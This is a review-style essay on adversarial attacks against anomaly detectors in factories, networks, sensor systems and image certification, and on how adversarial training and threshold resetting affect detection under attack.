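The attack also works at budgets below 8/255. Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection*, tested some of the same detectors at 2/255, where PatchCore scored 7.2, ReContrast 6.1 and DRAEM 1.3. DRAEM's score is lower than the 5.1 that Nafez and colleagues measured at 8/255. A larger budget permits everything that a smaller one does, so if both teams tested the same model, the attack at 8/255 was not the strongest possible one against DRAEM.

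### Training on attacked fake defects

The usual defence is adversarial training, which attacks the training examples during training and teaches the model to handle the altered versions correctly. It suits classifiers because their training data includes examples of every class. A detector trained only on normal images can learn that an altered normal image is still normal, but it has no altered anomalies to learn from.

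Nafez and colleagues added adversarial training to existing detectors. This raised PatchCore's score under attack from 3.9 to 14.3, SimpleNet's from 2.3 to 18.1 and ReContrast's from 0.0 to 5.1. GLASS, which already made artificial defects for its training, scored highest at 26.7, but all four scores were still far below chance.

PatchGuard is their answer to the missing anomalies. For each normal training image, it makes a fake defect in the following way:

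1. A standard image classifier produces a map of the regions that matter most to its decision. PatchGuard does this for the original image and three mildly altered copies and multiplies the four maps together. The regions that stay important are probably part of the object and not the background.
2. It picks a random point in those regions and places a tilted rectangle there, with sides between 5% and 30% of the image's width and height.
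3. It distorts the image heavily inside the rectangle and leaves the rest alone.

PatchGuard chooses the rectangle, so the exact location of the fake defect is known. It divides the image into patches and labels a patch as anomalous if the fake defect covers more than 5% of it. A vision transformer, a type of network that compares patches with one another, then learns to predict these labels. At each training step, a ten-step PGD attack changes both the normal image and the fake defect, within 8/255, to make the network's predictions as bad as possible. The network trains on the clean and attacked versions together. In use, an image's score is the average score of its highest-scoring patches.

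PatchGuard's training objective also includes a term that encourages each patch to draw on many other patches instead of a few. Adding this term raised the score under attack from 60.7 to 71.1 and lowered the score on clean images from 89.3 to 88.1. When Nafez and colleagues replaced the transformer with a convolutional network, ResNet-50, the clean score stayed at 88.1 but the score under attack fell to 27.6.

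The same model with ordinary training instead of adversarial training scored 94.7 on clean images and 12.9 under attack. Adversarial training therefore lowered the clean score by 6.6 points and raised the score under attack by 58.2. On three other datasets, it lowered the clean score by 2.8 to 6.0 points.

Nafez and colleagues call a slight loss of clean performance an acceptable trade-off, but that depends on how often anyone attacks the detector. PatchGuard gives a sound product a higher anomaly score than a defective one in 11.9% of clean pairs, compared with 5.3% for the same model without adversarial training and 0.9% for PatchCore. A factory with no attackers would therefore lose a lot of detection performance by using PatchGuard.

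Although better than chance, an AUROC of 71.1 under attack isn't very useful in practice either. If the scores followed two Gaussians of equal width, as in the earlier model, it would correspond to catching only about 6% of defects at an FPR of 1%. This is a rough guide, since real scores may be distributed differently.

COBRA, Mirzaei and colleagues' detector, also uses fake anomalies. It makes each one by applying at least two strong distortions to a normal image, such as rotating it, blurring it, or cutting out a piece and pasting it elsewhere. Some distortions, such as rotating a carpet, leave the image looking normal. COBRA therefore checks each fake anomaly against a statistical model of the normal images and tries again if it looks too ordinary. Training then pulls each image towards its attacked and mildly altered versions and pushes it away from its distorted counterpart. The anomaly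 score depends on how similar an image is to the closest training image.

On MVTec AD, COBRA scored 89.1 on clean images and 75.1 after 1,000 steps of PGD. With ordinary training it scored 95.2 on clean images and 5.8 under attack, so training against attacks lowered the clean score by 6.1 points, close to the drop for PatchGuard. On other datasets the drop ranged from almost nothing on photographs of clothing to 17 points on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs of everyday objects and animals. Training on MVTec AD took 95 hours, compared with 9 hours without the attacks. This is roughly the expected increase, since a ten-step attack adds about ten gradient calculations to every update.

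COBRA's 75.1 looks better than PatchGuard's 71.1, but the budget was only 2/255. Mirzaei and colleagues also tested larger ones:

| Budget | 0 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 5/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COBRA's AUROC on MVTec AD | 89.1 | 81.6 | 75.1 | 56.1 | 49.5 | 42.8 | 34.2 |

At 5/255 the detector is no better than guessing, and beyond that it starts to rank normal inputs as more anomalous than actual anomalies. Adversarial training seems to delay this failure rather than prevent it. An attacker can exceed the budget the defender trained for, limited only by how much change people or other checks would notice.

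Mirzaei and colleagues are unusual in also reporting error rates. With the threshold set to catch 95% of anomalies, COBRA's FPR on MVTec AD was 18.5% on clean images and 36.8% under attack. For Transformaly, a detector with ordinary training, it rose from 41.6% to 99.7%. These are oracle thresholds, so even after the threshold is reset to suit the attack, Transformaly flags almost every normal image. COBRA does much better, but it still flags over a third of normal products, more than most factories would want to inspect.

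### How strong were the attacks?

A detector that withstands one attack may still fail against a better one, so PatchGuard's 71.1 and COBRA's 75.1 are only upper limits on how well these detectors would do against the best attack. The results near zero are more certain, because one successful attack is enough to prove that a detector is weak.

Some of the detailed results suggest that the true AUROCs under attack are lower. PatchGuard's AUROC on photographs of capsules rose from 71.8 without an attack to 79.6 with one, and on screws it rose from 55.4 to 56.6. Leaving those images unaltered would have done more damage, lowering PatchGuard's average under attack from 71.1 to 70.5. COBRA's AUROC on carpets rose even more, from 60.7 to 84.9, and leaving the carpet images unaltered would have lowered COBRA's average to about 73.5.

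The oddest result comes from COBRA's test on handwritten digits. When the digit 1 was the normal class, the AUROC was 39.9 on clean images and 99.3 under attack. Either PGD was moving the scores in the wrong direction or there is a mistake in the numbers. (If it is a typing error, it also went into the average, since the ten published clean scores do average to the published 92.8.)

Average scores, however, were similar across attacks. PatchGuard's score on MVTec AD stayed between 69.2 and 74.8 under five other attacks, including AutoAttack, a widely used combination of several methods. COBRA's stayed between 74.8 and 79.8 under four other gradient attacks. So the averages are probably roughly accurate for attacks of this type, even though the results for individual products look unreliable.

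An attack can also be weak because it targets the wrong quantity. *FrameShield* (Nafez, Vasei and colleagues, 2025) studied video detectors that learn from labels for whole videos and use the highest frame score as the video's score. The gradient of that maximum passes through only the highest-scoring frame, so an attack on the video's score leaves most frames nearly untouched. *FrameShield* instead attacked every frame's score directly with a budget of only 0.5/255, raising the scores of normal frames and lowering those of anomalous ones, and found that this worked better.

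### Detectors that learn from a few images

PatchGuard and COBRA train a whole network on many normal images. Some newer detectors avoid this by using a general-purpose image network, such as DINOv2, without further training. The defender supplies 1 to 16 normal reference images, and the detector stores the DINOv2 features of every patch. It then scores each patch of a new image by its distance to the closest stored patch. The image's score is the average of the largest 1% of these distances.

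This design is hard to attack with gradients because the closest stored patch keeps changing as the image changes. To get around this, Khan and Krawczyk trained a small network to take a patch's features and predict its distance to the closest stored patch. The attacker uses the gradient of that prediction to alter the image, and the real detector then scores the result.

In an early version of the study, Khan and Krawczyk used FGSM at 8/255 and a simple linear predictor. With four reference images, the AUROC on MVTec AD fell from 97.6 to 59.7. With 16, the drop was almost as large, from 98.3 to 61.1. These results suggest that a little of the ranking survived this attack. In the revised version, they used a better predictor and 20 steps of PGD with the same budget, and they report that "the ordering collapses and flips". They changed the predictor and the attack together, so it isn't clear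 which mattered more, but the milder result reflected a weak attack rather than a robust detector.

The early version also suggested that high entropy could be a warning sign of an attack. Khan and Krawczyk converted the detector's scores into probabilities and measured the entropy of each one. Entropy is highest when the probability is 50%, so it measures how uncertain the detector is. With one reference image, the average entropy on MVTec AD rose from 0.12 on clean images to 0.49 on attacked ones, out of a possible 0.69.

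However, entropy depends only on the score, so an alarm for high entropy flags scores in a middle band. FGSM left many images in that band, but an attack strong enough to invert the ranking would probably push them past it, to scores where the detector misclassifies them with low entropy.

The revised version proposes a defence that leaves DINOv2 unchanged. The defence shifts the image by a few pixels in several ways, so the attacker's changes no longer line up with the grid of patches, and takes the median score for each patch. A small extra network, trained on the reference images, is meant to return altered features to their original values. On MVTec AD, the defended detector scored 97.7 on clean images, 78.2 under FGSM and 76.2 under PGD. An adaptive attack lowered the score to 67.1.

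These results are better than PatchGuard's on clean images and similar under attack. But a stronger attack may exist. This one raises the average score of sound patches and lowers that of defective ones, whereas the detector uses only the top 1% of patch scores. In a defective image, raising the scores of sound patches could even raise the anomaly score of the whole image. The early version listed attacks aimed directly at the top 1% as future work.

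### Time series and random noise

*ARTA* (Hojjati and Armanfard, 2026) applied a form of adversarial training to an autoencoder that detects anomalies in readings from several sensors over time. A second network, the generator, searches for short stretches of normal data where replacing the readings with each sensor's average would raise the anomaly score the most. The autoencoder is trained to give both the original and the altered data a low score.

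(The published formulas don't quite match this description. The altered series is X·M + B·(1 − M), where X is the original, B the averages and M a mask between 0 and 1. A mask of all zeros therefore replaces everything. But the generator's penalty also pushes the mask towards zero, which encourages large changes instead of small ones. This could just be a slip in the notation.)

Unlike in the image studies, the training improved results on clean data. Hojjati and Armanfard used VUS-PR, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and TPR over all thresholds and tolerates some imprecision in timing. The full method averaged 0.40 over ten datasets, compared with 0.29 when the generator didn't adapt to the detector and 0.23 without a generator.

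ARTA was tested for robustness by adding random noise to the test data. One test replaced between 1% and 20% of the readings with extreme values, and another added noise that drifts over time. ARTA's performance fell more slowly than that of three other detectors. These results are useful evidence about faulty sensors but provide little evidence about attackers, because nobody used the detector's gradients against it at test time.

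An attacker who knows the gradient can move a detector's score much further than random noise of the same size. Suppose the score is the sum of 10,000 inputs, and each input changes by one unit. The attacker can change every input in the same direction and move the score by 10,000. If the signs are random, the changes mostly cancel out, and the score typically moves by √10,000, or 100. A detector can therefore withstand random noise easily and still fail completely against projected gradient descent (PGD).

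ARTA also trains its generator only to make normal data look anomalous, so the training might protect against false-alarm attacks, but it gives no direct protection against evasion. It could conceivably make evasion easier, since it trains the detector to give altered data low scores.

### Who could carry out these attacks

All four image and video studies alter both normal and anomalous inputs. The attacks raise the score of every normal input and lower the score of every anomaly. Mirzaei and colleagues state this explicitly, and the other three studies build it into the attack formula through the sign of the label y.

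Somebody who has broken into a factory's camera feed could do this. They would need to know which products are defective to choose the direction, but they can find out by running the original detector on the clean image first, since it is right about 99% of the time. Khan and Krawczyk assume a little more, because their attack also uses a map of where the defect is.

Most attackers have less control than these experiments assume. A supplier hiding bad parts can alter only those parts, and someone sending malicious traffic can't alter anyone else's. The published drop in AUROC overstates the damage these attackers can do, because half of the attack consists of raising the scores of normal samples.

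PatchCore's results allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. If the scores again follow two bell curves of equal width, and the attack moves both groups equally far in opposite directions, it has to move each group by about 2.9 standard deviations to take the AUROC from 99.1 to 3.9. If the attacker can move only the anomalies, by the same distance, their scores are still slightly higher on average than those of the normal images, and the AUROC is about 62. So the near-zero result doesn't show that an evasion attack alone would invert the ranking.

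In the same model, a detector with an AUROC of 62 would still catch only about 3% of defects at an FPR of 1%, even with the best threshold.

The published AUROC compares attacked images with other attacked images. It doesn't show whether the threshold set before the attack would still work, or whether any single threshold would work if the attacker altered only some of the inputs. A detector could still rank anomalies above normal images under attack but flag every normal image, if the attack raised all the scores above the old threshold. This hardly matters when the AUROC is near zero, but the error rates of PatchGuard and COBRA in use could be considerably worse than their AUROC suggests.

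## Experiments that reset the threshold after an attack or shift

Several studies from 2026 reset a detector's threshold and measured how much detection recovered, which AUROC alone can't show. Most of their detectors are classifiers trained on labelled attacks, and some of the studies test a change in the data rather than an attack on the detector. A new threshold restored almost all of the lost detection in some cases and almost none in others.

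### Floods of text messages in Milan

In *Diff-DDoS*, Hussain, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to detect floods of traffic on a mobile network. They used records of outgoing texts, outgoing calls and internet activity in 81 neighbouring areas of Milan, called cells, for every ten-minute interval. The detector treats these numbers as a 9-by-9 picture with three colour channels and gives each cell a probability of being under attack.

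No public dataset of this kind contains labelled attacks, so Hussain and colleagues simulated them in 40 of the 81 cells. They first trained two networks, the small SimpleCNN and the 50-layer ResNet50, on crude attacks, which multiplied the number of text messages by 169.5. Both networks detected nearly all of these attacks.

Hussain and colleagues then made subtler attacks with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic data. They trained the model on normal traffic, used it to generate new examples, and multiplied the number of text messages in those examples by only 2 to 5. Neither network detected these floods at a threshold of 0.5.

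The next step was to retrain the detectors. In each of three rounds, the diffusion model produced 100 new attacks, steered towards ones that the current detector scored low, and the detector trained on them. For text-message floods this seemed to have failed. At a threshold of 0.5, ResNet50's F1 was still below 10%. F1 combines precision and the TPR into a single number:

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

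But ResNet50's AUROC on these floods was 1.0, so the attacked cells did score higher than the others. Hussain and colleagues chose a new threshold on 84 of the attack pictures and tested it on another 84. The new threshold, 0.05, raised F1 from 4.82% to 99.55%.

The FPR was zero at the new threshold, so it was also zero at the higher one. F1 is then 2·TPR/(1 + TPR), which means the TPR rose from about 2.5% to 99.1%. Of the 3,360 attacked cells in the test, the detector caught about 83 at the higher threshold and about 3,330 at the new one. Nearly all of the cells it missed at the higher threshold scored between 0.05 and 0.5.

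The old threshold failed because retraining had changed the scores, and retraining doesn't always change them in the same direction. A fresh retraining with the same settings gave an F1 of 100% on text-message floods at a threshold of 0.5. After retraining for attacks on internet traffic, the threshold was too low instead of too high. ResNet50 still caught every crude internet attack, but false alarms cut its F1 from 99.6% to 66.8%. Raising the threshold to 0.99 increased F1 to 86.3%.

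The number of false alarms is suspicious. The network caught all 6,720 attacked cells, so an F1 of 66.8% implies about 6,680 false alarms. That is 40 for each of the 167 normal pictures in the test, the same as the number of cells in every attack. Most likely, the simulated attacks always hit the same 40 cells, and the network had learned to flag those cells whether or not they were attacked.

This matters for the 99.55% because the test of the new threshold contained only attack pictures, so a network that always flagged the right 40 cells would score perfectly. ResNet50 had probably learned more than that, because its AUROCs on the full test, which includes the normal pictures, were between 0.95 and 1.0, while such a network would have an AUROC of about 0.84. But ResNet50's false alarm rate on ordinary traffic at a threshold of 0.05 could still be well above zero.

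### Why the small network didn't recover

No new threshold raised SimpleCNN's F1 on text-message floods above about 12%, and retraining the network with more weight on the attacked cells didn't either. Hussain and colleagues conclude that the network is too small to learn this attack.

The networks' results differed because ResNet50's scores separated attacked cells from normal ones better than SimpleCNN's did. After the first retraining, SimpleCNN's AUROC on these floods was 0.85. If its scores followed two bell curves of equal width, no threshold with an FPR of 1% would catch more than about 20% of attacked cells. ResNet50's scores for the two groups barely overlapped, so a well-chosen threshold could separate them.

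However, 12% can't be the best F1 available to SimpleCNN. Forty of the 81 cells in each attack picture are under attack, so flagging every cell gives an F1 of 80/121, or 66%. A search over all thresholds would have found at least that. The search probably stopped too early, and 0.05 may have been the lowest value it tried. Flagging every cell is useless, but the published figure makes SimpleCNN's ranking of cells look worse than its AUROC suggests.

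ResNet50's recovery also depended on labelled attacks. It is a supervised detector, and Hussain and colleagues chose its new threshold using labelled attacks from the same generator that produced the test data. An operator facing a new kind of flood wouldn't have such examples, but might not need them in this case. If normal traffic really does score below 0.05, a percentile of recent normal scores would also give a low threshold.

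### Guarantees restored without a useful answer

*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) found a similar split between three collections of network traffic. Its classifier returns a set of possible labels for each input, and the threshold controls how many labels the set includes. The aim is for 95% of the sets to include the true label.

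When the researchers altered the traffic, a threshold set on clean traffic missed the 95% target on all three datasets. Resetting it on traffic altered in the same way brought all three back to about 95%. The classifier still usually returned a single label on HIKARI-2021, but on the other two datasets it reached the target mostly by returning several labels at once.

This is because the true label always stayed among the top two of the five candidates on HIKARI-2021, but often ranked lower on the other collections, so a set had to be large to include it. A set that contains both "normal" and "flood" may meet the target, but an operator can't tell from it whether to respond.

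### Unfamiliar attacks and a hundred labels

New kinds of attack can also cause problems for a detector, even if nobody designed them to fool it. In *When Calibrated Detectors Meet New Attacks*, Alalawi (2026) tested three classifiers on two standard collections of simulated network traffic, NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15. The NSL-KDD test file contains 17 types of attack missing from the training file, while both UNSW-NB15 files contain the same attack categories.

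Alalawi was mainly interested in probability calibration. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and accuracy. A group with an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 75% has a gap of 0.20.

On data like the training data, the error was at most 0.03 for every classifier. On the NSL-KDD test file it rose to between 0.17 and 0.21, largely because the classifiers confidently labelled unfamiliar attacks as normal. On UNSW-NB15 it stayed below 0.07.

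Recalibrating the probabilities on held-out training data didn't fix this. The error on NSL-KDD rose from 0.206 to 0.208 for XGBoost, a classifier built from many small decision trees, and from 0.170 to 0.205 for a random forest. Another method, isotonic regression, also lowered the AUROC of both classifiers substantially when Alalawi fitted it on training data. Isotonic regression maps scores through a step function, so it probably gave the same score to inputs that used to have different ones.

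Labelled records from the new data worked much better. With 100 of them, isotonic regression cut XGBoost's error from 0.206 to 0.047. The lowest error with any number of labels was 0.032, so the first 100 gave about 90% of the possible gain.

However, each sample of a hundred records included only 4 to 8 of the 17 new attack types. None included the rarest category, in which an ordinary user tries to gain administrator rights. The average error is low because the common categories dominate it.

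### What the threshold contributed

A lower calibration error doesn't by itself mean better detection, and Alalawi separated the two by calculating the penalty for each detector's mistakes. Suppose a false alarm has a penalty of 1 and a missed attack has a penalty of r. If an input has a probability p of being an attack, the average penalty is r·p for ignoring it and 1 − p for flagging it. Flagging therefore has the lower average penalty when p is above 1/(1 + r). For r = 10, this threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09.

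That rule works only if the probabilities are right. The table gives the average cost per record on NSL-KDD for r = 10.

| Scores | Threshold | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 1.97 | 2.12 |
| Original | 1/11 | 1.65 | 0.82 |
| Original | Tuned on labelled new data | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Recalibrated on labelled new data | 1/11 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

About 43% of the test records are normal, so flagging every record would give a loss of 0.43. The original probabilities gave a higher loss, even at the threshold that theory recommends. Tuning the threshold on the original scores worked as well as recalibrating the probabilities, and better for the random forest. As Alalawi concludes, most of the reduction in loss came from setting the threshold correctly.

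The threshold that minimizes weighted error still raises many false alarms. When Alalawi doubled the weight of a missed attack from 10 to 20, XGBoost's weighted error with a tuned threshold stayed at 0.13, and at a weight of 5 it was 0.12. Because the error hardly changes with this weight, nearly all of it must come from false alarms, which implies that between a quarter and a third of normal records are flagged. That trade-off is worthwhile in a dataset where 57% of records are attacks, but on a real network, where attacks are rare, nobody could investigate that many alerts.

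Recalibration did have a separate benefit for telling the attacks apart. XGBoost calculates five probabilities for each record, one for normal traffic and four for attack categories, and picks the largest. Recalibration lowered the inflated probabilities for normal traffic, so an attack category had the largest probability more often. For attacks in which an outsider tries to gain access to a machine, the TPR rose from 8% to 55%, while the share of normal records classified correctly fell only from 97% to 95%. A single threshold between "attack" and "normal" can't correct the choice among attack categories.

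Recalibration didn't restore detection for every kind of attack. In a separate test on UNSW-NB15, Alalawi removed one family of attacks at a time from the training data. For most families, the detector still caught at least 98% of attacks. The exception was fuzzers, programs that bombard a system with random input, where the TPR fell from 90% to 40%. Recalibrating with labelled fuzzers in the sample lowered the TPR further, to 34%.

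Fuzzers are also the family that most resembles normal traffic, but a detector that had seen them in training caught 90% of them. The inputs can therefore be distinguished from normal traffic, and the problem seems to be in the scores. Both lower figures are for the default threshold, so a lower threshold might have caught more, with more false alarms.

### Raising the threshold only at certain times

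*Improving the Reliability of Anomaly Detection for Encrypted OPC UA Traffic* (Beuster et al., 2026) addresses the opposite problem, too many false alarms. The detectors monitored industrial machines on a private 5G network. Because the traffic was encrypted, they could use only features such as its timing and volume. They tended to raise an alarm when a device lost its connection and reconnected, because its traffic then looked unusual.

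Ha and colleagues left four trained detectors and their scores unchanged. They used the network's signalling messages to identify when a device was reconnecting, and raised the threshold only during the reconnection and for 35 seconds afterwards.

These periods made up 27% of the test recordings without attacks. In them, the four detectors had FPRs between 6.9% and 13.4%, compared with 4.5% to 6.0% at other times. To choose the higher threshold, Ha and colleagues used separate recordings, some with attacks and some without. They picked the one with the fewest false alarms that didn't lower the TPR by more than a fixed amount. Here are the results for XGBoost:

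| TPR loss allowed when choosing | Threshold near reconnections | FPR near reconnections | TPR lost in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.520 | 10.3% | 0 points |
| 0.5 points | 0.591 | 9.3% | 0.5 points |
| 1 point | 0.703 | 7.3% | 1.4 points |
| 2 points | 0.830 | 5.2% | 2.6 points |
| 5 points | 0.981 | 2.0% | 5.9 points |

When Ha and colleagues allowed no loss of TPR, three of the four detectors kept their old threshold and the fourth detector's threshold barely changed, so resetting gained almost nothing. The highest thresholds removed 73% to 81% of the false alarms near reconnections but lowered TPR by 5.4 to 6.3 percentage points. For XGBoost, this meant about 184 fewer false alarms in 11 hours of traffic, while TPR fell from 81.4% to 75.5%.

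(Ha and colleagues count every five-second window between the first and last burst of an attack as part of the attack, including the pauses. Some of the lost detections may therefore come from pauses.)

These averages also understate the loss near reconnections, because the threshold changes only there. If those periods made up 27% of the attack recordings too, XGBoost's TPR within them fell by about 22 points. An attacker who could make a device reconnect would therefore have good reason to do so just before attacking. Ha and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who trigger or fake these events. In their recordings, the attack and the reconnection always affected different devices, so they also didn't test an attack on a device that happened to be reconnecting.

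The study also doesn't compare this method with a threshold that is slightly higher at all times, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from knowing when devices reconnect. The limits on lost detections weren't reliable either. For example, with a limit of 1 point, the support vector machine lost 1.8 points on the test recordings.

### Setting the threshold on attacked images in advance

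A defender can attack the detector before an adversary does and use the results to set the threshold. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) did this for a system that certifies photographs as authentic.

The system tries to recreate an image with known AI image generators. If a generator can recreate it closely, somebody could have made the image with that generator, so the system does not certify it. A poor reconstruction gives a high score, which leads the system to certify the image instead of raising an alarm. The attacker therefore tries to increase the scores of AI-generated images.

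Hashmi and colleagues first set the threshold at the 99th percentile of scores for generated images, so that at most about 1% of them would get a certificate. For images from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the threshold was 0.0365. They then attacked the same images with PGD at a budget of 8/255 and took the 99th percentile again, which raised the threshold to 0.038.

Twenty existing detectors of AI-generated images did far worse under PGD. The best had an accuracy of 93% before the attack, but none stayed above 1.75% under it. A new threshold can't repair detectors that get almost every image wrong in both classes. But the attack barely moved the top of the certification system's score distribution, and a slightly stricter threshold was enough.

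Fewer authentic images get certificates under a stricter threshold. Hashmi and colleagues don't report the share of authentic images that pass at 0.038, but they did score 3,000 images from Reddit, of which 61 passed at 0.0365 and 55 at 0.038. Raising the threshold to allow for the attack therefore reduced the number of certificates by about a tenth.

Most of the loss had already happened at the original threshold, where only 2% of the Reddit images passed. Some of the rejected images may have been AI-generated, since nobody had checked where they came from. But the system probably rejects most authentic images as well. The scoring formula gives about 0.022 for the average measurements of the known authentic images, well below either threshold. Hashmi and colleagues accept this high rejection rate because they consider a false certificate much worse than a missing one.

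A threshold of 0.038 may not be strict enough. The system recreates images through a long chain of calculations, and the attack computed its gradients from an approximation of that chain. Weak gradients could explain why PGD had so little effect. In a separate test, PGD raised the score of one generated image only from 0.0148 to 0.0154. Adding heavy random noise to generated images produced a score of 0.0366, just above the original threshold. That much noise is easy to see and exceeds the PGD budget, but the result shows that the score can move much further than the attack moved it.

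The 1% limit also applies to each image separately, while an attacker can make as many images as they like. If 1% of generated images pass, the chance that at least one of 100 independent images passes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Hashmi and colleagues tested an attacker who makes 100 images and keeps the one with the highest score, and the attack failed. But all 100 images came from a single prompt, about a hungry man outside a pizza shop, so they were probably much more alike than 100 independent images. An attacker could also try prompts for scenes that are harder to recreate.

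### What a reset threshold can prove

The defender gets different amounts of help in these studies, which affects how much the results prove. An oracle threshold is an upper limit on recovery, so it is most informative when it fails to restore detection. In *CORVUS*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2026) found that an attack lowered the AUROC of one score for detecting a language model's hallucinations from 0.736 to 0.481, so even an oracle threshold would probably recover little.

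Success with such a threshold is weaker evidence, because the defender still has to find the threshold. Hussain and colleagues needed 84 labelled attack pictures, and Alalawi's defender needs somebody to label records from the new traffic. Both studies tested their thresholds on data separate from the labelled data, which is fairer than using the same data twice. But in each study the two sets came from the same source, so neither shows what happens when the attack changes again.

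An attacker may well change the attack in response to a new threshold. Suppose a detector has a threshold of 6, and 99% of normal inputs score below 3. An attacker lowers an anomaly's score from 10 to 5 and stops there because the alarm no longer goes off. The defender then lowers the threshold to 4 and catches the anomaly again with hardly any new false alarms, so resetting the threshold appears to have fully restored detection. But if the attacker can lower the score further, to 3.9, the anomaly will evade the new threshold too.

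An attack that lowers the score as far as its budget allows gives a more reliable result. If the anomaly still scores 5 after the attacker has lowered its score as far as possible, knowing that the threshold is now 4 doesn't help them. Hashmi and colleagues' attack similarly pushes the score to its limit, but upward. They also assume that the attacker knows both thresholds, so their stricter threshold should still work against anyone who uses the same attack with the same budget.

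The other experiments don't test a response of this kind. Hussain and colleagues steered their training attacks towards low scores, but they made the test attacks without using the retrained detector, and they leave adaptive attackers to future work. The AUROC of 1.0 means only that attacks made without knowledge of the 0.05 threshold scored higher than normal traffic. An attacker who knew the threshold would try to score below it, and the experiment doesn't show how hard that would be.

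## Experiments with attackers who control only some inputs

In the attacks on images, the attacker controlled every pixel. Someone attacking a water plant, a car or a home network usually controls much less, and most of these attacks do less damage. But controlling a few well-chosen sensors can be enough to evade a detector, and some changes don't affect its score at all, so no threshold can catch them.

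### Why packets and sensors are harder to alter than pixels

An image remains valid whatever brightness from 0 to 255 each pixel takes, but network traffic has to follow stricter rules. A port number must be a whole number below 65,536, and the average packet size in a connection must equal the total bytes divided by the number of packets. *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that common attacks on traffic classifiers often break such rules. When the researchers allowed only valid inputs, the severity of most attacks fell by between 52% and 99.8%.

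Readings from physical equipment also have to agree with one another. If a tank is filling, its level should rise at a rate that matches the flow into it. If an attacker replays yesterday's normal readings on half of the sensors, the replayed values will probably conflict with the readings from the other half.

*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) describes earlier studies of this problem in water plants. Erba and colleagues found that replaying old readings worked poorly when the attacker controlled fewer than 95% of the readings. But they also designed attacks that learned the physical relationships between readings and preserved them. These attacks hid real intrusions, worked against several types of neural network and ran in real time on an industrial testbed. Zizzo and colleagues hid attacks on SWaT, a small water-treatment plant built for research, by altering an average of 2.87 of 12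 sensors.

An attacker may be unable to reach some sensors because they are in a locked cabinet or send their readings over a protected connection. The attacker can then alter only the readings from the other sensors.

### Fooling a protected sensor through its neighbours

*Budgeted Adversarial Attack against Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (Xaviar and Ardakanian, 2025) presents BETA, an attack on one sensor's anomaly score that doesn't alter that sensor's readings. BETA targets detectors that learn which sensors are related. One of these, GDN, predicts each sensor's next reading from the recent readings of related sensors. Its anomaly score is the prediction error relative to the sensor's typical errors.

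Suppose a tank's level reads 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the detector predicts 0.5 from the flow readings. The error of 0.4 raises an alarm. An attacker who can't alter the level reading can alter the flow readings until the detector predicts 0.85, which reduces the error to 0.05. The attacker can also cause a false alarm when the level is a normal 0.5 by altering the flow readings until the detector predicts 0.9.

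The attacker knows which sensors the detector links but not its parameters or architecture. They can send it queries and observe its decisions. They can also intercept the other sensors' readings, which arrive in batches, and hold back their own until they have seen the rest. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker trains a substitute detector on the real detector's answers.
2. A program for explaining neural networks finds the sensors with the most influence on the target's score.
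3. If there are too many, the attacker keeps the ones with the best-connected neighbours.
4. Ten steps of PGD on the substitute determine how to change those sensors' readings.

Xaviar and Ardakanian tested GDN and a newer version, TopoGDN, on SWaT (51 sensors and actuators), the water-distribution testbed WADI (127) and air-quality monitors in Fresno, California (41). In the main experiment, the attacker could alter five sensors, each by up to 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1. The table includes AUC-PR, the area under the curve of precision against TPR. Like AUROC, it doesn't depend on a threshold, but random guessing scores about the share of anomalies in the data, which is 0.12 for SWaT.

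| Detector and data | F1 before | F1 under attack | AUC-PR before | AUC-PR under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDN, SWaT | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| GDN, WADI | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| GDN, Fresno | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| TopoGDN, SWaT | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| TopoGDN, WADI | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| TopoGDN, Fresno | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

In Fresno, altering one sensor lowered GDN's accuracy on the target sensors from 86% to 50%, and altering six lowered it to 25%. Altering every sensor except the target lowered it only slightly further, to 23%. The attacks had less effect on WADI, where altering one sensor lowered accuracy from 90% to 88% and altering six lowered it to 62%.

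BETA can cause both missed anomalies and false alarms, but the published figures combine the two, so they don't show which is easier to cause. In one example from SWaT, changes to a flow sensor and a chemical analyser made GDN miss real anomalies at a tank-level sensor and report false ones there.

Hiding an anomaly may be harder in practice than these results suggest. GDN normally raises an alarm if any sensor's score is too high, but Xaviar and Ardakanian checked only the target's score. An altered flow reading could itself set off an alarm, which would defeat an attempt to hide an anomaly but would hardly matter to an attacker who wanted a false alarm. A change of 0.1 also isn't tiny, since it equals 100 millimetres on a level sensor that measures up to 1,000 millimetres.

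(The published formula also sets the readings of all the other sensors to zero, including the target's, instead of leaving them unchanged. This is probably a slip in the notation. If the software did the same, the attack would be much stronger than described.)

### How much a new threshold could recover

Xaviar and Ardakanian set GDN's threshold at the highest score in a set of normal validation data and kept it there during the attack. On SWaT this threshold was 26.4, which means an error more than 26 interquartile ranges (the width of the middle half of the errors) above the median. One odd reading in the validation data can push such a threshold very high, so it might have been possible to lower it without causing many more false alarms.

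Their test with random changes suggests that the threshold made a big difference. Replacing five SWaT sensors' readings with random values lowered GDN's F1 from 0.85 to 0.57, but its AUC-PR fell only from 0.91 to 0.87. With an AUC-PR that high, some other threshold must have had an F1 above 0.7. If none did, precision at a TPR of r could be at most 0.7r/(2r − 0.7) for r above 0.54, and the AUC-PR could be at most 0.85.

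For BETA, the same calculation guarantees an F1 of only about 0.39, barely above the 0.38 that GDN scored with its old threshold. A new threshold might still have helped, but the AUC-PR doesn't show that it would.

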